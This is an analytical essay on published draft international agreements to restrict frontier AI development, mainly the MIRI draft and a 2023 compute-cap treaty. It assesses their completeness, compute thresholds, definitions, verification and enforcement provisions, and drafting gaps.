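# Draft international AI agreements: how complete they are and how quickly they go out of date

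## What does it take for a draft AI agreement to be ready to use?

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty or looser pact between governments that limits or supervises how states and companies build the most capable AI systems. No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may be. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several agreements to give governments a starting text if they decide to act. One of these, by Miotti and Wasil (November 2023), would set a global cap on training compute.

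The fullest of these drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. Its staff expect artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called the MIRI draft here, has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress toward ASI.

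A draft is "shelf-ready" if it is complete enough for governments to start negotiating from it immediately, even if it is far from ready to sign. Scher and colleagues, who wrote a draft agreement, expect the parties to redraft it with expert help and divide its contents among several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons. One treaty set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), another restricted the spread of weapons, and others cut the American and Soviet arsenals.

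### Why write a treaty that no government has asked for

Washington and Beijing talk about AI, but at a much lower level of commitment. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. (American officials now write "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is different from ASI.) War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as voluntary confidence-building measures with no enforcement or verification. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident mechanism was still not working in mid-November. Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement. Trump also declared that the United States opposes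 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Scher and colleagues want measures already prepared when world leaders are ready to act. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, is that political will for a policy can appear suddenly, perhaps after an alarming crisis or a near miss. MIRI gives no historical example of this. It expects governments to start by tracking chips within their own countries and talking over secure lines, and to agree to binding limits later, rather than going straight to the full agreement.

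A stronger reason to draft early is that the work takes a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent negotiation to reach START I, the 1991 treaty that limited their nuclear warheads and launchers. A prepared text would not settle conflicts of interest like theirs, but it can shorten the technical work, which is long for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways for one government to check on another's AI work and concluded that the vast majority still need years of research and development. They think physical inspections could often stand in for the missing technology. Engineers cannot know what to build until someone has written down what inspectors must establish.

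A draft agreement written in advance becomes outdated while it waits to be used. Scher and colleagues believe the design in their MIRI draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they warn that new capabilities or development methods could weaken it. They also ask readers to treat many of its quantities "only as guesses" that need further study, and say they kept the figures in the articles to make the text more concrete. Negotiators using the draft now would therefore still need to settle many of its numbers.

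### The parts of a treaty

A multilateral treaty is commonly a single instrument with a title, a preamble, a main text, final clauses, a signature block and, where appropriate, annexes, according to the United Nations' handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

The main text sets out the obligations, meaning what the parties promise to do or not to do. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to carry out underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. The central promise in the MIRI draft is similar, but it limits the amount of computing in a training run. Definitions settle what the promise covers, and they matter a good deal when the technology is still changing. Scher and colleagues point out that if a treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might develop another kind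 of AI that the treaty didn't cover and race ahead with that.

Verification covers the processes and tools that make one party more confident that another is keeping its word. START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and each side also gave the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Institutions are the bodies that run such checks and make decisions. The MIRI draft sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body beneath it. Enforcement is the response to a breach. The draft's measures range from sanctions and visa bans to military action against AI hardware as a last resort, which goes further than most treaties do in writing.

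The final clauses are mostly procedural and cover how parties resolve disputes, amend the text, join and leave. The United Nations still advises drafters to write them precisely, because they can have a significant effect on substance. The clause on entry into force, for example, usually sets a condition that must be met before the treaty binds anyone. The founding terms of the International Copper Study Group (1989) required acceptance by states that together accounted for at least 80 per cent of trade in copper, and those of its jute counterpart set the figure at 60 per cent. An AI agreement could similarly require acceptance by states that together hold a given share of the world's AI chips. None of the fifteen articles of the MIRI draft sets a condition for entry into force, although two of its deadlines run from that date. Parties have 120 days to register and consolidate their larger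 groups of chips, and the first review conference takes place after three years.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (quoted in Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Most arms control treaties do have such a clause, with a notice period. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must give up its larger groups of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. Finke recommends four months, reasoning that signatories need time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke also finds that writers on AI agreements have paid little attention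 to how one would end, and that none of the earlier treaties in the survey sets criteria for ending it.

Amendment clauses set out how the parties can change the text. Annexes hold technical detail, and parties can often change them more easily than the articles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments.

### Computing, and how to count it

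Most drafts regulate the computing that goes into AI, so a reader needs a few terms. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets the parameters, usually in two stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts them over an enormous body of data until the model has picked up general patterns. Post-training is any later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the computer adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely. Inference means running the finished model, as happens each time someone asks ChatGPT a question, and it doesn't change the parameters.

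Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three million billion billion. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban on post-training starts at 10²³ FLOP, and the draft counts any work on a model that already existed when the agreement took effect as post-training.

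Chips differ in speed, so drafters count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The MIRI draft puts this at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The chip does about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

Suppose that someone owns sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips that are busy half the time. The group then performs

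16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Sixteen H100s would need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (a "covered chip cluster") to be in a declared and monitored facility. Without this rule the cap would be hard to police, because a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twelve days under the same assumptions.

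If the law converted everything to 16-bit operations, a developer could halve the official total by switching to 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues close this small drafting gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Why computing stands in for danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do rather than by how much computation the training uses, but they say that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Waiting to test the finished model is also risky, because if a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its creation, which requires more invasive measures. A cap on training computation applies before the model exists and limits something that can be counted.

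*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power practical to govern: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much land and power. A government can deny someone a physical chip far more easily than it can stop an idea from spreading. Chips and the operations they perform can both be counted. Few firms make the hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to that work. Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging supply chain, though they still judge monitoring feasible.

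*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for an international AI body, favours capping computing power because AI of every design needs it, so a cap does not depend on guessing which design will succeed.

The same proposal acknowledges that a cap works only while computing remains a strong indicator of how advanced a model is, and that the threshold may stop being viable if capable models become smaller and cheaper. Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious, calling the size of a pre-training run "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Hooker, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. These doubts don't affect the claim that computing can be counted. The argument for a compute cap is therefore strongest on enforcement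 and much weaker on accuracy, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

### Four grades of completeness

Some parts of a draft may be more fully written than others. Four grades describe how complete a part is, and they apply to individual provisions because one draft can contain provisions of all four grades.

| Grade | When it applies | Example from the MIRI draft |
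| --- | --- | --- |
| Written in full | Negotiators could accept or change the wording as it stands | The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Partly written | The provision exists but leaves an essential choice open | Checks on how chips are used: six possible methods, with the choice left to the technical body |
| Left to an annex | The text sends the decisive detail to an annex that nobody has written | The exact definition of "AI chips" |
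| Absent | No provision deals with the matter | Conditions for entry into force |

Some cases are borderline. The MIRI draft describes AI chips in general terms, as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations, and adds a bracketed note that an annex would need to define them more precisely. The grade depends on that missing definition, because a customs officer would need it to decide whether the agreement covered a crate of processors.

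A high grade doesn't show that a provision is right. The 10²⁴ limit is written in full but is, by its writers' own account, a guess. Leaving something to an annex is not always a fault either. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons says little about how inspections work, and each country settled those details separately with the IAEA. But the IAEA, whose statute dates from 1956, already existed when the treaty entered into force in 1970, while the Coalition Technical Body exists only on paper.

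### Outdated numbers and failed assumptions

Even a fully written provision can become unworkable before it is used, in two ways that need different fixes.

A number in an agreement is outdated when it no longer marks the level of capability it was chosen to mark. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was above the MIRI draft's limit in August 2025. If the trend held for a year, a developer could then train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP and stay within the limit. The provision would still be sound, and lowering the number would make it work again.

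A failed assumption is a premise about how AI is built or used that no longer holds, and changing a number in the draft can't fix it. The MIRI draft focuses on training and lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through use alone. If an existing model turned out to be able to do much of the work of AI research, its owners could use it for that without further training, so even a training cap of 10²² FLOP would not stop them. Governments would then need rules on inference, which the draft does not contain.

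One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether changing the number in the clause would solve the problem. Even a large, sudden improvement in algorithms may make only the number outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Changing the number would not help if a new kind of AI needed few specialised chips, because that would undermine the premise that chips are the thing to watch.

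Some repairs would also be faster than others. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a dangerously high cap immediately, and the change would stand for thirty days before it needed the Executive Council's approval. Adding a system of controls on inference would probably count as a fundamental revision, which requires an amendment that both the United States and China agree to.

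## Which draft agreements have been published, and how complete are they?

Some of the published texts consist of numbered treaty articles, which a negotiator could accept, strike out or reword. Others describe in ordinary prose what an agreement should contain. Writers on the subject, such as Finke, tend to list both kinds together as proposals to limit AI, but only a text in articles can be shelf-ready. A government that began from a prose proposal would first have to turn it into legal obligations, and its lawyers would find questions that the proposal left unanswered.

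### The drafts of 2023

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation appeared on its own website in 2023 as a "treaty blueprint". Its clearest influence is on *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published that November. The paper cites the blueprint as a source of principles, along with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, had co-written the MAGIC proposal a month earlier.

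The compute-cap treaty has fourteen articles and is open to every state. It would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate those between that level and a lower "Danger Threshold". The Moratorium Threshold starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure MIRI chose two years later. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. The treaty lists examples, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities, but each state decides which safeguards to require. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and ASI regardless of how much compute they use, but it gives no test for recognising either.

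The compute-cap treaty's main ban covers possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing models. This provision is now out of date. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. They think no one could now stop people from using those models, so the MIRI draft restricts only further training of them. A government that joined the compute-cap treaty today would be promising to stop its citizens from keeping models they have already downloaded.

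The treaty has no institution to run it. The parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would check compliance, research how to control very powerful AI, and adjust the two thresholds. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build ASI safely. Until the agency exists, nobody clearly has the power to change a threshold. A conference in Geneva would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold and "discuss possible changes", but the treaty gives it no voting rule. The treaty also has no procedure for amending the rest of the text.

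The enforcement provisions are just as incomplete. Each state would take "appropriate measures", report its own large concentrations of advanced hardware, and report suspected builders of highly dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council. States would negotiate a protocol for outside investigators later. The treaty does not specify how much hardware counts as a large concentration, so two governments could apply the reporting rule honestly and declare very different sets of data centres.

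One article, which has no counterpart in the MIRI draft, commits every party to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a training run or withdrawing public access to a model. These tests would give a government some evidence that it could carry out an order to stop. They also need no agency or foreign inspectors, so governments could adopt this article on its own.

The final clauses are the most complete part of the treaty. They cover signature, ratification and later accession, name the UN Secretary-General as the official who keeps the documents, and make the text equally authentic in six languages. A state can withdraw by giving six months' notice and stating the extraordinary events behind its decision. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies it, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force, though it would bind only them.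 The text also needs proofreading: Article XI refers to a "FLIP threshold", and Article VIII has two paragraphs numbered 3.

### The MIRI draft, article by article

The MIRI draft instead puts the two leading AI powers in charge, with other states joining them. A version also appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its preamble has almost the same wording, with "Treaty" in place of "Agreement".

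| Article | Main provision | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Purpose | No party builds ASI or permits work that materially advances toward it | Little: Articles IV to IX spell out the forbidden work |
| II. Definitions | Defines twenty terms | The exact meaning of "AI chips" and of the equipment for making them |
| III. Coalition | Creates the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body | How further states join the Council |
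| IV. Training | Bans the largest training runs and makes medium-sized ones depend on approval by US and Chinese inspectors | How the technical body monitors an approved run |
| V. Chip consolidation | Moves covered chip clusters into declared facilities and makes parties update a register every 90 days | How to certify the destruction of a chip |
| VI. Chip production | Tracks new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility | Which factories and production steps count |
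| VII. Chip use | Puts declared clusters under continuous on-site checks | Which methods the inspectors use |
| VIII. Research | Restricts work on better general-purpose AI, on evading the compute limits and on faster AI chips | Which research parties must ban and which they need only monitor |
| IX. Checks on research | Requires a national agency in each state that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes breaches | The international checks, for which it lists only options |
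| X. Information and inspections | Pools intelligence, protects whistleblowers and opens suspected sites within 24 hours of a Council decision | The list of approved inspectors |
| XI. Disputes | Gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it | Any deadline for the Council's ruling |
| XII. Protective Actions | Allows sabotage, seizure or military force against ASI projects as a last resort | How strong "credible evidence" must be |
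| XIII. Reviews | Allows the technical body to test models that developers train within the limits | Which tests it runs |
| XIV. Revision | Allows the Council to amend the text by consensus and calls a review conference every three years | What the conference can decide |
| XV. Withdrawal | Requires a year's notice and the surrender or disabling of large chip clusters | Whether the departing state receives any compensation |

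Some of the open points are minor, such as the list of inspectors, which negotiators could agree on quickly. The missing deadline for the Council's ruling in Article XI matters more, because Scher and colleagues chose very short time limits so that states would wait for a ruling before resorting to force. An accused state must answer within five days, but the Council may then take as long as it likes.

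Seven bracketed notes in the articles leave details to annexes that nobody has written. Six concern chips: what counts as an AI chip, what equipment makes one, which factories and which production steps inspectors would monitor, how parties would destroy old chips, and how they would support research into better monitoring. The seventh concerns the monitoring of approved training runs. The agreement relies mainly on controlling hardware, so most of the missing details concern its main method. No article specifies who would write the annexes or whether they would bind the parties in the same way as the articles.

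The draft also has smaller legal faults. Article III lists the articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change, but omits Article VIII, on research. Article VIII nevertheless gives the technical body power to change the boundaries of restricted research "in accordance with" Article III. Article III also lets the head of the technical body change those boundaries in an emergency. The intention is easy to guess, but a state that objected to a new research ban could argue that only the emergency power applied.

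The commentary gives negotiators fallback positions, which the compute-cap treaty lacks, but does not draft them as treaty text. Instead of a single 120-day deadline for moving covered clusters, Scher and colleagues sketch a staged schedule. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come first, within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 would follow in the next thirty. Scher and colleagues note that staging gives states more chances to hide chips. For parties worried about withdrawal, they suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or moving important AI infrastructure to third countries.

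Two larger gaps are easy to miss because the paper discusses both subjects at length outside the articles. One is how the agreement ends. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of success over several years in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. None of these conditions is in the fifteen articles, and Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. The Council could raise the limits or amend the text, but the articles don't specify when it should.

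The other gap is in the steps leading up to the agreement. Scher and colleagues outline a hypothetical six-stage route, and the fifteen articles take effect only at the fourth stage. In the first, the two governments issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give advance notice of major training runs. In the third, they turn voluntary openness into commitments and test the methods for checking chips. These three stages exist only as bullet points, so governments following the route would first need documents that nobody has drafted.

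### Proposals in prose

Most other proposals describe an agreement but don't provide its text. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. It examines only the technical measures for checking compliance, not the rules that parties accept or the institutions that enforce them. Its tables list 34 kinds of measure. Based on these tables, the MIRI draft includes 26, *A Narrow Path* and *Building the Pause Button* include ten each, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes eight.

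These totals show breadth, because Koopmanschap and Barten credit a proposal with a measure once it includes one policy of that kind. They also count material outside the articles. For example, they credit the MIRI draft with restricting access to cloud computing for states that stay out, but its articles contain no such restriction and its commentary only raises it as an option. Even so, a few generous marks can't explain the gap between 26 and ten. Koopmanschap also co-wrote *Building the Pause Button*, so rivalry can't explain its lower score.

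*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, April 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the figure in Miotti's 2023 treaty, and require a licence above a lower limit. It would also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. Changes that make an existing model more capable would need a licence regardless of how much computing they use. This would cover improvements that use too little computing to reach a numerical limit, but somebody would have to decide which changes count. To check compliance, it relies on inspectors, satellites, aircraft, electricity records and identity checks on cloud companies' customers. Koopmanschap and Barten find no whistleblower protection in it, although the 2023 treaty had an article on the subject.

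Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is a revised and expanded version of his 2023 paper. He wants governments to "close the gates" to human-level AI and superintelligence, with a ban above one limit and licences above another. Finke reads his position as a case for never building AI beyond certain levels, in which case an agreement would not need a clause on ending it. That would simplify the drafting but make agreement harder to reach, since states usually want a way out. Aguirre's measures include approval before training, shut-off switches in chips, and cryptographic proofs of what a set of chips has trained. Koopmanschap and Barten find that his proposal has no on-site inspectors and no method for locating hidden chips. It therefore relies heavily on the proofs, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty might use.

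*Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and others, June 2025) proposes tamper-proof chips that stop working after a set number of operations, licences that a chip can check offline, a register of chips, export controls and caps on chip production. Such a system could enforce a limit without an inspector in every building, provided that manufacturers had already built the mechanism into the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing in the proposal for discovering chips outside the system, including the millions sold before anyone designed the mechanism.

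In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield and others review earlier proposals and recommend a treaty of their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Their recommendations include provisions for states to check on each other. The review draws on sources ranging from the 2023 blueprint and the compute-cap treaty to a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI and a plan to certify whole countries as having adequate AI rules. It would help a negotiator see what has already been suggested, but it contains no draft articles.

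Belfield's plan, as summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides the work among four arrangements: national laws that depend on computing, an international agency modelled on the IAEA, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied states and companies to develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues also expect the work to be divided among several agreements in practice. However, Belfield's allies would keep developing the most advanced AI together, whereas the MIRI draft would stop everyone from doing so.

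In a paper written for a workshop in the summer of 2026, Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have already agreed to a limit on training compute similar to MIRI's, and considers how they would relax it. Finke expects the limit to rise in steps and judges possible triggers for each step by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the trigger reflects whether the danger has fallen. The others are respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification, and precedent in earlier treaties.

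These qualities can conflict. An expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race as soon as it passed. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might resent having to accept its decision. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and a fixed period in which a new organisation, set up at the start, works out the conditions for resuming development. The fixed period gives the parties time and avoids a dispute over those conditions at signing, but it leaves the hardest clause to a body that does not yet exist, much as the compute-cap treaty does with its agency.

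Finke leaves the wording of the limit and the means of checking it to others. The agreement Finke assumes is weaker than MIRI's because no state can switch off another's chips, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also accepts that AI would keep improving under such a limit, whereas the MIRI draft would restrict the research behind the improvement.

### What governments have negotiated

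Governments themselves have negotiated one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI safety treaty for signatures*, the Council began work in 2019 by asking a committee whether such a treaty was feasible. A second committee then drafted and negotiated the text, which opened for signature in September 2024.

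All 46 members took part, as did the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and six other states, including Israel and Australia. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and companies were also involved. China did not participate. The Convention shows that a broad group of governments can agree on a binding text about AI in about five years, but it is little evidence of whether the United States and China could.

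The Convention also does not limit how capable an AI system may be. It addresses AI's effects on people's rights and on democratic institutions, so its official title describes it better than Data Phoenix's term, "AI safety treaty". Opening for signature is also an early step, because a state normally has to ratify a treaty after signing it before it is bound. The drafts that would limit frontier AI have not reached that step. Researchers and campaigners wrote all of those described above, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed the international proposals, as of April 2026, at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

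Governments have been more willing to use computing thresholds in their domestic rules, where crossing a threshold triggers duties and not a ban. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a potential systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers above a set computing threshold to report to the government, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing. In all three cases the authorities depended on developers to report their own computing figures. The MIRI draft would put foreign inspectors inside data centres with a veto over training runs, which is much more than any of these governments had asked of its own companies under those rules.

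### The texts compared

The table applies the four grades of completeness to the compute-cap treaty and the MIRI draft, the two texts with articles that negotiators could mark up. "No wording" means that a proposal has no treaty language on a matter, even if it discusses it at length. The verification column shows how many of 34 kinds of measure Koopmanschap and Barten credit to each proposal.

| Text | Definitions | Verification | Institutions | Enforcement | Amendment |
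| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Partly written: no figure for large concentrations of hardware | Partly written: states report on themselves, with inspections still to negotiate | Partly written: a promise to negotiate an agency | Partly written: "appropriate measures" and reports to the Security Council | Absent for the articles; thresholds depend on the future agency |
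| MIRI draft (2025) | Mostly written in full; two chip terms left to an annex | Partly written: the technical body chooses the methods (26) | Written in full, except for how states join the Council | Written in full, from sanctions to military force | Written in full |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | No wording | No wording (10) | No wording | No wording | No wording |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | No wording | No wording (8) | No wording | No wording | No wording |
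| *Building the Pause Button* (2025) | No wording | No wording (10) | No wording | No wording | No wording |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | No wording | No wording | No wording | No wording | No wording |
| Finke's agreement (2026) | No wording | No wording | No wording | No wording | No wording |

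## Would the definitions hold up in use?

Article II of the MIRI draft defines twenty terms, and most of the definitions are complete enough to negotiate over. Applying them would be a harder test, because an inspector or a university lawyer would have to decide whether a particular program or room of machines fell under the agreement, and officials in Washington and Beijing would need to reach the same answer. They might disagree about ordinary cases such as a spellchecker, a weather model, a hospital's imaging model, one large AI server or a room of gaming cards.

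### What counts as AI

Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that "performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions" in the physical, social or cyber world. They adapted the wording from a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley and acknowledge that it may be too broad. They want it to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheck and image recognition, but as written it covers both. A person needs cognition to spot a misspelt word, and a program that corrects the word has acted in the cyber world. A hospital model that looks for tumours in scans qualifies even more clearly, because it learned from examples.

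Miotti's compute-cap treaty lists six descriptions of AI, and a system has to meet only one to count as AI. One is a set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could describe a pocket calculator. Another closely resembles the definition in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Such systems must also perceive their surroundings, build models from what they perceive by automated analysis, and use those models to work out options. A spellchecker built on a language model probably meets those conditions. One that looks up words in a fixed list probably doesn't. The treaty loses this precision because a program that does not meet the narrow description can still meet one of the other five.

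Treaty drafters could not refer to the American definition, as a recent bill in the U.S. Congress does, because Congress could then change China's obligations by passing an ordinary statute.

The broad definition of AI matters little for the spellchecker, because the main duties in both treaties depend on an amount of computing, and Article IV of the MIRI draft places no burden on a program merely because it is AI. The breadth matters where a duty has no computing threshold. Article VIII of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, for example, restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". If a graduate student invented a method for planning delivery routes without machine learning, the program would count as AI because it plans, and officials would have to decide whether the method was a new paradigm.

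The hospital has a similar problem. The draft puts restrictions on improving "methods used to create frontier models", but defines these as the broad set of methods used in AI development, including the selection of training data. The word "frontier" therefore doesn't narrow the restriction. A hospital team that found a better way to choose scans for training would have improved one of these methods. Scher and colleagues intend to exempt safe AI built for particular applications, so the team would have to rely on that exemption.

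### Superintelligence without a test

Scher and colleagues define ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test this by experiment, because a successful trial would kill everyone. A failed trial would prove little, since the system might do better with more time or other tools. Because the definition says "could", whether a system qualifies also depends on human defences. The same system might meet the definition in a world that is badly prepared for engineered viruses but not in a better-prepared one.

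The compute-cap treaty compares AI with people instead. It defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and ASI as exceeding them in "most or all domains". Researchers can at least measure performance on tasks, but the treaty doesn't list the tasks or specify whether human level means an average adult or a leading expert. Two governments could examine the same chatbot and disagree in good faith about whether the treaty banned it. The MIRI draft doesn't define human-level AI, even though Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

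Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft avoids the testing problem with a legal presumption. If someone develops AI in violation of the limits in Article IV without the technical body's authorisation, the parties must assume that the developer aims to create ASI. Inspectors then need to establish only how much computing the developer used and whether it had permission, not what the model can do.

Article IV already bans the training, so the presumption isn't needed to make it unlawful. But the presumption makes it much easier to bring a facility under Article I, which forbids states from seeking ASI, and Article XII, which allows force against ASI projects.

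A drug company might train a model of protein shapes with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body may exempt medical technology above the limit, so the company would comply if it had permission. Without permission, other governments must treat the company as trying to build superintelligence, even if its model can only predict protein shapes. That alone would not justify an attack, because force remains a last resort and Article XI first gives the accused state a chance to answer, but the dispute would still begin with a very serious accusation.

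The text doesn't specify whether an accused state may rebut the presumption about its aim, for instance by handing over the model. It also doesn't make clear which limits trigger the presumption. Besides its bans, Article IV requires developers to report runs above 10²² FLOP and wait for approval. A university laboratory that forgot to report a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, about two weeks' work for sixteen H100s, may or may not have violated "the limits described in Article IV". Negotiators could fix both problems by applying the presumption only to the outright bans and letting the accused state rebut it.

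The presumption also leaves out some developers it should cover. It refers only to Article IV, so it doesn't apply to a secret laboratory that breaches Article VIII by developing better algorithms but keeps its training runs small. It also doesn't apply to training within the limits. MIRI describes its cap as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train ASI with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement. If the gamble failed, accusers would have to rely on the definition that nobody can test.

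Under the compute-cap treaty, by contrast, exceeding the cap counts only as a breach of the cap. That is fairer to the drug company, but it doesn't help officials apply the treaty's separate ban on human-level AI and ASI.

### Training runs and how to count them

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by today's methods or by some other kind of search or learning. The compute-cap treaty doesn't define the term. It sets its thresholds by "the compute required to develop" a system, which could mean only the final run or also include years of failed experiments.

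MIRI's wording includes an oddly narrow explanation of parameters, in brackets, as specifications of how information moves "through a neural network". An AI of another kind would have no parameters in that sense, so the training cap would arguably not apply to it, leaving only the research restrictions. This partly defeats the purpose of the broad definition of AI, which Scher and colleagues chose so that developers could not escape the agreement by abandoning machine learning.

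The narrow definition usefully excludes conventional weather models. They solve equations for the movement of air and water and are not trained as neural networks, so the cap does not limit how much computing they use. Like any other developer, a weather service would need approval to train a neural network on past observations using more than 10²² FLOP.

A more serious weakness is that the definition doesn't specify whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and lets developers do runs below 10²² FLOP without reporting them. Twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each would together exceed 10²³ FLOP, but none would need to be reported. Sixteen H100s could finish all twelve in about eleven weeks, under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use in their estimates. The definition could close this gap by counting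 all training on a model and its descendants together, but officials would then need to know each model's history.

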